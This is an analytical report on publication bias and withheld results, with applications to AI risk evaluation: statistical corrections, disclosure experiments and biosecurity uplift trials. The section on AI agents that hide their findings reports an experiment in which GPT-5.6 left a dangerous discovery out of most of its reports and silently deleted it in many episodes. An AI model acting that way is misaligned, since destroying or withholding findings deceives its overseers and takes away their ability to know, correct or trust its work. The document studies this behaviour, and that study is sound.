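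It is hard to know how well these corrections perform even for ordinary bias. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) cites a search that found nearly 100 statistical and graphical methods by 2013. Researchers had tested few of these methods on cases where the amount of missing evidence was known.

One attempt to check corrections for publication bias compared meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) with large replications run across many laboratories. Even after correction, the meta-analyses gave considerably larger effects, and the researchers concluded that the corrections were ineffective. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* argues that this reasoning is circular because it assumes publication bias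 caused the difference, when the replications might differ from the original studies for other reasons. The objection is fair, but it also means the comparison can't show that the corrections work.

### Reweighting the alarming results

An analyst can assume a publication rule instead of estimating one, and see how much the conclusion changes. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele developed a simple form of this method. In *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, Mathur (2024) compares it to opinion polls, which give extra weight to people who rarely answer. If significant results in the expected direction are three times as likely to be published as other results, each of the other results should count three times. In the worst case, where the preference for those significant results is almost infinite, the analyst averages only the other results.

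Mathur applied the worst case to 99 trials of two kinds of needle for lumbar puncture. Together, the trials suggested that the newer needles cut the risk of headache by 50%. The 68 trials without a significant benefit still suggested a cut of 29%, so no amount of this bias could account for the whole benefit. In a set of cancer drug trials, the same analysis changed an apparent 18% reduction in the rate of disease progression or death to a 3% increase, with a margin of error that included no effect.

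Mathur tells analysts to use their knowledge of the field to decide which results are more likely to be published. For AI evaluations, those could be the reassuring ones, in which case the alarming results need extra weight. For example, if eight reassuring published results average 0.1 and two alarming ones average 1.0, the unweighted mean is 0.28, and giving the alarming results extra weight raises it.

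| Assumed chance of publication for alarming results | Corrected average |
|---|---|
| Same as for the others | 0.28 |
| A third as high | 0.49 |
| A tenth as high | 0.74 |
| Almost zero | 1.00 |

For a reader who would worry at 0.5, the conclusion depends on whether alarming results have less than about a third of the usual chance of publication. That question is easier to debate than the shape of an unobserved distribution. The method also works with small and varied sets of studies, which selection models often can't handle.

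Reweighting published results to account for missing ones has two limits when the missing results are the alarming ones. If no alarming result is public, there is nothing to reweight. The method also relies on the published alarming results being typical of the hidden ones. The corrected average can never exceed the average of the published alarming results, so it will be too low if laboratories publish the mildly worrying findings and withhold the worst.

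A related approach assumes a value for the share of all studies that were published. *Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta‐Analysis of Sparsity* repeats an analysis of 27 studies of a blood test for bacterial infection, assuming that share is 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. The analyst still has to specify how a study's results affect its chance of publication, so the paper applies three different rules.

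### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski is known for an approach that assumes almost nothing about missing data. It fills the gaps first with the lowest possible values and then with the highest, and the true figure must lie between the two resulting estimates.

Suppose an outsider lists ten AI models and five kinds of danger, which makes 50 combinations that developers could have tested and reported. Results are public for 40 of them, and 12 of those 40 (30%) show a concerning ability. The true share across all 50 could be anywhere from 24% (12/50), if none of the 10 unreported combinations would show a concerning ability, to 44% (22/50), if all of them would.

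The width of this range always equals the unreported share, however many concerning results are public. If half of the combinations were unreported, the range would run from 15% to 65%. Only reporting more of the missing combinations would narrow it, so more studies of the kind already published would not help.

The analyst can narrow the range by assuming why the results are missing. If developers mostly withhold results because they are hazardous, the hidden ones should be at least as likely to be concerning as the public ones. The true share of concerning results is then between 30%, the published figure, and 44%. If the missing results are mostly null results that nobody wrote up, the true share is between 24% and 30%.

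Bounding works for shares because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%. It also works for an average if the scale has a maximum, such as 100 points of uplift. An estimate of deaths or money lost has no obvious maximum, so the worst case is unlimited. Bounds on a share also give little information about how severe the worst hidden result is, because a mildly concerning result counts the same as a catastrophic one.

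### Studies with a known denominator

All of these methods would be more useful if researchers knew how many studies had been done, including unpublished ones. The best evidence on publication bias comes from researchers who started with a full list of studies and checked what happened to each one. Page and colleagues call such a list an inception cohort if it identifies the studies before anyone knows their results.

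The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a list of antidepressant trials, published or not, because a company that wants a drug approved must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for an article matching each trial.

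| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journal readers would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the true figure was 51%. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

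These figures also show a weakness in worst-case bounds, which allow for unpublished results but assume that published ones are accurate. Someone who knew about all 74 trials but relied on the journals would have counted 48 positive results, 3 negative and 23 unknown. The bounds would run from 48/74 to 71/74, or 65% to 96%. The true figure of 51% is outside this range because 11 of the published results were misleading.

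Funnel plots did no better on the same trials. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* examined plots of the published results for each of the 12 drugs and found no asymmetry, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. There were only about four published trials per drug, far fewer than the ten that Sterne and colleagues recommend. Published AI evaluations are often too few to meet that recommendation as well.

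Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs. The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effects fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale of effect size. New rules introduced between the two groups of trials had required researchers to register trials and report their results. Turner and colleagues could not show that these rules caused the improvement, and the newer trials were also about three times as large.

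In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits used a similar list from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for places. Reviewers check each proposal first, including whether the study is large enough to detect an effect, so a null result is unlikely to mean that the study was poor. Franco and colleagues searched for papers on 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they had found no paper.

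About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results. This gap arose mainly because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, rather than because journals rejected them. Among the experiments that were written up, the strength of the results had no significant effect on publication. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had abandoned a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication, nine had turned to other projects, and two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

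A count like this can separate withheld results from those that nobody wrote up. Published results alone can't distinguish between the two.

The TESS count also provides a check on estimates made without knowing how many studies were run. Strong results in the TESS experiments were about three times as likely to be published as null results. Briggs and colleagues used published political science articles and a model of publication to estimate that significant results were between ten and a hundred times more likely to be published. Andrews and Kasy's figure for psychology and economics was over 30. The populations differ, and Franco and colleagues thought that researchers who had competed for a place in TESS would try harder than most to publish. Briggs and colleagues also found that null results faced less of a disadvantage in randomised experiments, which is what TESS runs. Still, estimates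 of the most studied form of publication bias differ tenfold, which suggests caution about estimates for AI, where far less is known.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) estimates how far the literature in other fields over-represents positive results. This measure, the "null result gap", is about 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan is concerned about AI systems that generate and test scientific hypotheses, because they learn from this skewed record. Such a system retrieves papers, generates ideas from them and evaluates the ideas automatically. If each stage favours positive results, the distortion compounds. Chauhan estimates that it grows by a factor of 2.18 over the three stages, or about 1.3 per stage.

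Chauhan describes these as first-order estimates, and the factor of 2.18 depends on the multipliers chosen for each stage. The estimates also concern missing null results, so they can't be used to correct for withheld dangerous ones. But a similar problem could arise if people use AI systems to summarise the evidence on AI risk, because a system that treated the public evaluations as complete would repeat any bias in them.

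### What can be used on AI evaluations now

Three features of AI evaluations rule out most of these methods. There are few comparable studies, often fewer than the ten needed for a funnel plot. Results are also reported on different scales. One evaluation reports uplift in percentage points, another a test score, and a third only whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold. Finally, the models change, so two studies a year apart do not measure the same thing.

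Changes between models can also look like publication bias. If developers run larger and more careful tests as their models become more capable, later studies will be more precise and show larger effects, so the funnel plot will be asymmetric even if every result is public. Andrews and Kasy's second approach also fails in this case, because it assumes that the true effect is unrelated to precision. Page and colleagues list a fast-moving field as a warning sign in itself, since some results may be missing only because they take longer to appear.

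Fail-safe N, Egger's test and selection models all need a standard error for each study, or enough information to calculate one. This information is often unavailable, and some system cards don't even give confidence intervals.

| Method | Main obstacle | Usable on AI evaluations now? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal's fail-safe N | Assumes that hidden results average zero | No |
| Orwin's version, reversed | Needs one scale and a guess at the hidden average | Yes, for similar models on one test |
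| Funnel plot, Egger's test, trim-and-fill | Too few studies; scores affect precision | No |
| p-curve | Loses the strongest evidence first | No |
| Selection models | Too few studies; blind above the hazard line | No |
| Reweighting, reversed | Needs some alarming results in public | Yes, for similar models on one test |
| Worst-case bounds | Needs a list of possible results | Yes |

Worst-case bounds suit AI best because they need no common scale. An outsider can reduce each evaluation to a yes or no, such as whether the model gave substantial help with a dangerous task. The outsider should choose one definition of a yes for all developers before looking at the results. Counting how many models crossed their own developer's threshold would mix several definitions. Grouping the models by release date avoids averaging weak old systems with strong new ones.

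Building the list is harder. Anyone can list the released models and the main kinds of danger, as in the example with 50 combinations, and mark which combinations have a public result. This counts possible reports rather than tests actually run, since a blank may mean that nobody did the test. The bounds account for these blanks if the aim is to estimate how many of the models have the ability, tested or not.

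Unreleased models are the largest gap. If companies had five more models that outsiders didn't know about, the full list would have 75 combinations, 35 of them unreported, and the range would widen from 24–44% to 16–63%. Outsiders would keep using the narrower range.

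## Experiments on concealment and on how readers treat silence

Readers can allow for missing results without statistics by distrusting laboratories that stay silent. Since the early 1980s, economists have asked whether this distrust is enough to make people disclose what they are hiding. They have tested this in experiments where people play games for money, and many of the players were not suspicious enough of silence.

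### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that a seller gains nothing by hiding facts about a product's quality, because buyers will assume the worst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains this argument, known as unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience concludes that the silent firms have worse news. The firm with the next best news then has a reason to disclose too, and this continues until every firm has done so.

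Suppose five AI companies have each tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Their scores are 1 (the safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each company wants to look as safe as possible. While they all stay silent, readers assume that each has the average score of 3. The companies with scores of 1 and 2 look better if they publish, so they do. The three silent companies now average 4, so the company with a 3 publishes as well. The remaining two average 4.5, so the company with a 4 publishes. Only the most dangerous model's score is still unpublished, and readers can infer that it is 5.

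If this happened in AI research, withholding could never make the public underestimate the risk. But that holds only if readers know that each company has a result and companies cannot publish a false one. Models of voluntary disclosure usually assume that whatever a firm discloses is true, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Even a true score can be far too low if the company tested its model half-heartedly.

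Everyone must also agree on which results are good news. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses firms that do not know what their audience wants, for whom silence may be the safest choice. AI companies are often in this position, since a high score on a hacking test could alarm regulators but impress investors.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even though releasing it would not reduce their firms' future earnings. Some managers have nothing to disclose, so investors cannot be sure whether a silent manager is one of them or is hiding bad news.

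The same scores show how this stops the unravelling. Suppose five of ten companies have not tested their models and the other five have scores of 1 to 5. Readers cannot tell which companies have run the test, and the untested models average 3. If the companies with scores of 4 and 5 stay silent, the seven silent companies average (5 × 3 + 4 + 5)/7, or about 3.4. A company with a 4 therefore looks safer by staying silent. A company with a 3 still looks safer by publishing, so the unravelling stops there, with the two most dangerous results hidden.

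A hazard norm, a custom of not publishing results that could help an attacker, gives companies another excuse for silence. The excuse works because a careful company will withhold some safe results too. If it never discusses its pathogen tests, whatever they find, readers can't infer from its silence about one test that the result was dangerous. They could if companies withheld only dangerous results. Companies also have other harmless reasons for silence, such as trade secrets and unfinished analyses.

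The norm also weakens the penalty for silence. In the unravelling argument, companies publish because readers think badly of those that don't. But a company that cites a hazard as its reason for withholding results may look more responsible than a competitor that publishes everything.

### What a silence is worth

How much a silence should worry a reader depends on how often laboratories withhold safe results. Suppose 10% of tests find a danger, and laboratories withhold 90% of the dangerous results and 30% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 tests, they would withhold 90 of the 100 dangerous results and 270 of the 900 safe ones. Of these 360 missing results, 90 are dangerous, so a reader who sees no result should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 25%.

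The next table changes only the share of safe results that laboratories withhold.

| Safe results withheld | Chance that a missing result is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

If laboratories withhold no safe results, readers are right to assume the worst about a silence, as Grossman and Milgrom expected. If laboratories withhold 90% of safe results, they withhold safe and dangerous results equally often, and readers learn nothing from a silence. A missing report from a laboratory that normally publishes everything is therefore much more worrying than another from a secretive laboratory.

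The 25% figure applies only if readers know that a laboratory ran the test. Suppose laboratories never run half of the possible tests, for reasons unrelated to danger, and outsiders cannot tell these tests from those with withheld results. For every 1,000 tests that laboratories run, they leave another 1,000 unrun, and 100 of those would have shown a danger. The chance that any one missing result would show a danger is then (90 + 100)/(360 + 1,000), or 14%.

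Readers can misjudge the share of dangerous results in either direction. Only 10 of the 640 published results are dangerous, so a reader who ignores the unpublished ones would conclude that 1.6% of results are dangerous, less than a sixth of the true share. This error is called selection neglect: treating the evidence one sees as if nothing had been filtered out. A reader who assumes that every unpublished result is dangerous would count 370 in 1,000, or 37%, nearly four times the true share.

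### Laboratory tests of suspicion

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument directly. One player, the sender, had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet, but could not lie. Another player, the receiver, then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. According to the instructions in the online appendix, participants received cash, and the amount depended partly on their own and other people's decisions and partly on chance.

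Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, the 2015 version of the paper, reports that they disclosed less often than the theory predicts. Withholding made sense because many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. Receivers mostly acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was misjudging what silence meant. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely tied to how much they withheld. They seem to have withheld bad news because they expected receivers to judge silence too favourably.

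The game has one important similarity to an AI company reporting to its readers, which is that the sender chooses what to hide. But it can't separate poor reasoning about missing evidence from poor guesses about another person's motives. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed the need to guess motives by replacing the sender with a computer that followed a rule everyone knew.

In Enke's experiment at the University of Bonn, the computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants estimated the average of the six, and earned more the closer they got. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only if it needed them to reach a minimum of three. Before starting, participants had to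 answer questions correctly to show that they understood this rule.

In one round, participants first saw 150, and most people would then guess that the average was high. The computer showed them 110, 150 and 110, and held back 50 and 90. A participant could infer that both hidden numbers were below 100, which makes 70 the best guess for each. The best estimate of the average is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130.

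The 74 people in this version of the experiment gave an average answer of 119, about halfway between the two. A control group of another 38 people saw the same four numbers and also a 70 in place of each hidden number, so they had the same information without having to infer it. Their average answer was 110.

Enke scored each answer from 0 (fully allowing for the missing numbers) to 1 (not allowing for them at all). Over eight rounds, people who had to infer the missing numbers scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their mistakes lowered their expected earnings over the eight rounds to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group. The effect varied, and in three of the eight rounds the median participant gave the right answer.

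The average hides a split between two types of people. Enke estimated the best-fitting score for each participant in the main version and two variations, and for 60% it was either 0 or 1. Among those who stuck to one method, 87% either corrected fully or did not correct at all. Readers of the same published evidence might divide similarly, with some working out what is missing and others never considering it.

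Enke then ran more versions of the experiment to find out whether people failed because the sums were too hard or because they didn't think about the missing numbers. In one version, the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so participants had no biased selection to correct for. They only had to remember that a hidden number would be 100 on average, but many still averaged only the numbers they could see.

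In another pair of versions, a hidden number had to be 70 whenever a participant's first guess was high. The versions differed only in their visible numbers, which were awkward ones such as 104 and 136 in one version and always 70 or 130 in the other. People neglected the hidden numbers much more when the visible ones were awkward, although the hidden numbers were equally easy to work out in both versions. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Both results suggest that people forgot about the hidden numbers because they were busy with the visible ones. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what missing information implies.

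*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other investors' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because sophisticated investors reject more of the bad projects, so the outcomes others see look better than a typical project's would.

In the same way, AI laboratories could mislead naive readers more as they get better at recognising dangerous results. In the example with 1,000 tests, if laboratories withheld 99% of the dangerous results instead of 90%, the share of published results showing a danger would drop from 1.6% to 0.16%. A reader who ignored the silences would mistake this for a tenfold improvement in safety.

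### Would AI researchers do better?

AI researchers know that companies withhold some results. Knowing this may not stop them from neglecting what is missing, since Enke's participants also knew the rule for what was withheld and had passed a test on it minutes earlier. Jin and colleagues found that repeated feedback made people more sceptical, but AI researchers rarely get any, because withheld results seldom come out soon enough to correct a wrong estimate. In Enke's experiment, prompt feedback on six practice rounds made no difference. Complexity made the neglect worse, and a system card is far more complicated than the six numbers in that experiment.

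Researchers may also account for missing results better than Enke's participants did. They have weeks to think, while his sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and they can discuss the gaps with colleagues. Those who study dangerous capabilities are also often reminded that some results are missing. If one line on a screen can halve the neglect, constant talk of information hazards might reduce it at least as much.

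None of these experiments recruited AI researchers, forecasters or officials, so it is untested which of these influences is stronger in those groups. In a test, one group of researchers could estimate the risk from a set of system cards with some results removed under a known rule, while a control group saw a note in place of each missing result.

Researchers can avoid selection neglect completely and still be badly wrong, because they lack information that Enke's participants had. The participants knew how many numbers there were and exactly how the computer chose which to show. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of safe results those companies withhold, and in the table above, changing that share moved the chance of danger from 10% to 100%.

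Some readers may over-correct. In Enke's scoring, a score below 0 means that a participant moved further from the visible numbers than the evidence justified. Some participants scored below 0, but Enke attributes scores outside the range from 0 to 1 at least partly to typing and arithmetic errors. The experimental evidence for over-correction is therefore weak, and neglect was clearly the more common mistake.

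Over-correction may be more common among people who think about secrecy all the time. Soviet physicists were right to be alarmed when they noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and stories like that encourage people to read danger into every gap. Nonlinear's notes advise that the situation is probably worse than it looks, but give no estimate of how much worse. A reader who applied this advice to all 360 silences in the example would end up close to 37%.

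If three-quarters of readers ignored the silences and a quarter assumed the worst, their average estimate would be about 10%, which is correct, even though each reader's estimate would be wrong. A survey that reported only the average would not show this.

### AI agents that hide their findings

In all of these experiments, whoever chose what readers would see knew what was missing. As AI systems take over more research, the people in charge may not know what is missing either. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what AI models do when they come across a dangerous scientific result that nobody else knows about.

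Kezin and colleagues told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military. In one version the discovery was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. They never described any finding as dangerous or mentioned weapons or misuse, so the model had to recognise the danger for itself.

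Each prompt included one main finding and two or three additional ones from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). Kezin and colleagues kept the additional findings the same within a field and tried eight different main findings. Five of the eight were dual-use, meaning people could use them for good or harm.

The models were GPT-5.6 and Astra from OpenAI, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of episodes it deleted the finding without reporting it. In one mathematics episode, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary results. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always disclosed it when they did.

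If an agent deletes its only copy of a result and reports nothing, no human ever learns that the result existed. The company's own records would be incomplete, and an outside reviewer with full access to its reports would find nothing wrong. In ordinary withholding, by contrast, some of the company's employees know about the result and can change their minds later. In the file drawer case, researchers still have the data from the null results they didn't write up.

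The difference between the models matters for the same reason. In Andrews and Kasy's terms, a deletion that the agent discloses is censoring, which people can investigate, while GPT-5.6's silent deletions are truncation. Silent deletions are especially hard to notice here because the reports still contained ordinary findings and so looked complete. Enke's participants overlooked missing numbers even though they knew there were six in total, and readers of an agent's report have no such total to check against.

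A clean report from such an agent is very weak evidence that a project found nothing dangerous. Suppose one research project in 100 produces a dangerous finding, and the agent leaves out 93% of these findings. Out of 10,000 projects, 9,900 produce no dangerous finding and 93 produce one that the agent omits, so 9,993 get a clean report. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a dangerous finding only from 1% to 0.93%. If the agent reported everything, a clean report would lower the chance to zero.

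Running many copies of the model would not ensure that one of them reports a dangerous discovery. Among human groups, the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that somebody eventually publishes. But if ten agents made the same discovery and each independently had a 93% chance of omitting it, there would still be a 48% chance that none of them mentioned it. Copies of one model would also probably agree on what is too dangerous to report, which would raise the chance that they all stay silent.

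Omissions like these would directly distort estimates of AI risk, because an AI system's dangerous discoveries are among the best evidence of what it can do. If a company's model broke modern encryption and deleted the proof, the company would underestimate what the model can do and publish that underestimate in good faith. The same could happen if companies used AI agents to run dangerous-capability evaluations and the agents left out the alarming scores, but Kezin and colleagues tested only scientific discoveries.

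The scenario is invented, so the 93% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 hides findings in real work. The models were told about their discoveries rather than making them. They also could not warn anyone privately, so they had to choose between silence and a report that might reach the military. Summerfield and colleagues' objection to the blackmail experiment applies here too. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, and a claim to have solved factoring is a strong hint that the scenario is artificial.

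The comparison between models is more convincing than the rates. All four models faced the same situation, and three rarely deleted anything, so the scenario did not force GPT-5.6 to destroy the finding. The experiment also shows that the model can recognise a dangerous result without being told and keep it from the people it works for.

GPT-5.6's choice was not obviously wrong. Kezin and colleagues compare it to a choice made by the physicist Leo Szilard. He worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and the next year he filed a secret patent to keep the idea from spreading. But Szilard kept a record and could decide later whom to tell.

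Kezin and colleagues could measure the omissions because they had supplied the findings and knew what each report should contain. A company could do the same with its own research agents by planting a few known results among the real ones and checking what share of the planted results the agents report. This would work only if the agents could not tell which results were planted.

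## Published tests of AI help with chemical and biological weapons

AI companies withhold details on chemical and biological weapons more deliberately than on most other dangers, but researchers have published a series of uplift trials since 2024, with results ranging from no measurable help to a threefold improvement. All of these trials concern biology. Public evidence on chemical weapons comes mainly from written tests and a few expert reviewers.

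### The missing comparison with internet search

The first alarming papers described demonstrations rather than uplift trials. In June 2023, Soice, Esvelt and colleagues reported on an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested suitable viruses and ways to avoid safety checks. Later that year, Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 gave far more help with such questions after they removed its safeguards. Removing safeguards is cheap when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

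Critics objected that neither paper compared the chatbots with a search engine. Chatbots learn largely from public text, so the students might have found the same information online. A demonstration without an internet-only group measures how many people succeed with a chatbot, but not how many would have succeeded without one. Suppose 60% of people can find a dangerous fact with a chatbot. This would be alarming if only 10% could find it with a search engine, but not if 55% could.

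Two trials published in January 2024 included a comparison group without AI. In one of them, RAND, a US research institute, asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly lower, but chance could explain both differences. The novices' plans had flaws that made success extremely unlikely. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial partly measured the safeguards. RAND did not name the models, so readers could not tell which products the result applied to.

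OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI published sample material after removing the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen.

These results supported the critics, at least about the models of 2023, because any advantage over a search engine was too small for the trials to detect. The reply is that the early papers were largely a warning about later models, which only trials of newer models could test. Gopal and colleagues put "future" in their title.

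### Tests by companies and governments

Anthropic ran trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a model's help. The models helped noticeably, which was one reason Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier uplift trials had very few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10.

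Outsiders also found the results hard to interpret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. In the Opus 4 trial, the internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. Either the scale went above 100% or no model could reach the threshold, but readers could not tell which because Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a marking scheme might help an attacker. But publishing the range of possible scores would not, so fear of misuse cannot explain everything that companies leave out.

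Anthropic later also tested experts. PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group. This difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

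In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven companies had disclosed about chemical and biological tests of their leading models. Anthropic described more than ten evaluations in detail, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave numbers in moderate detail. Meta reported testing Llama 4 but gave no numbers. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI disclosed nothing, so readers could not tell whether these three had withheld results or never run the tests.

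The UK's AI Security Institute has published worrying results without naming the models. It tested five models from major companies in May 2024 and identified them only by code names. This avoids telling attackers which model to use, but it also prevents readers from comparing companies or checking the results. By late 2025 the institute was reporting that the best models had surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

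Troubleshooting on a screen is different from working in a laboratory, and public studies of laboratory work were still tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with harmless bacteria. Those with an AI model did slightly better than those with only the internet, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

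### Two trials with opposite results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

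Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

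The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected much higher rates than the trial found. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but not against a moderate one.

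Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with the same generation of models. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI answered about 17% correctly, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. On a difficult test of virology troubleshooting, the AI users scored 27.7%, above the expert average of 22.2%. Almost 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

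The study's headline claim is that AI users were "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats it. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so AI users got about 3.4 times as many answers right. The study's design is also weak, because only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and they alternated between using AI and not using it rather than being assigned at random.

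According to the same review, AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Many sceptics of AI-assisted weapons had predicted this, because laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have agreed, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

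A reanalysis published in November 2026 weakens this explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right components for one task from a supplied list, a step that needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the AI users as requesting the right components, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong components, which they then used.

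Of the 56 AI users, only 29 chose components and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Dividing by all 56 gives a success rate of 21%, which makes manual skill look like a bigger obstacle than it was. The models in the test often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### Whether newer models help more

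| Trial | AI tested | Participants | Task | Result with AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two unnamed models | 36, mixed experience | Written plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | 0.25 to 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | One reasoning model | 10 novices | Laboratory | Slightly better, not significant |
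| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | Written virology task | 1.97 times the score |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 57 novices | Computer tasks | About 17% correct, against 5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists | Written plan | 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 |

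On written and computer-based tasks, the effect of AI grew from undetectable in the 2024 trials to substantial in the later ones. Better models are probably the main reason, but the tasks and participants also changed, and the RAND trial used models with their safeguards on. These differences also rule out most statistical corrections for missing studies.

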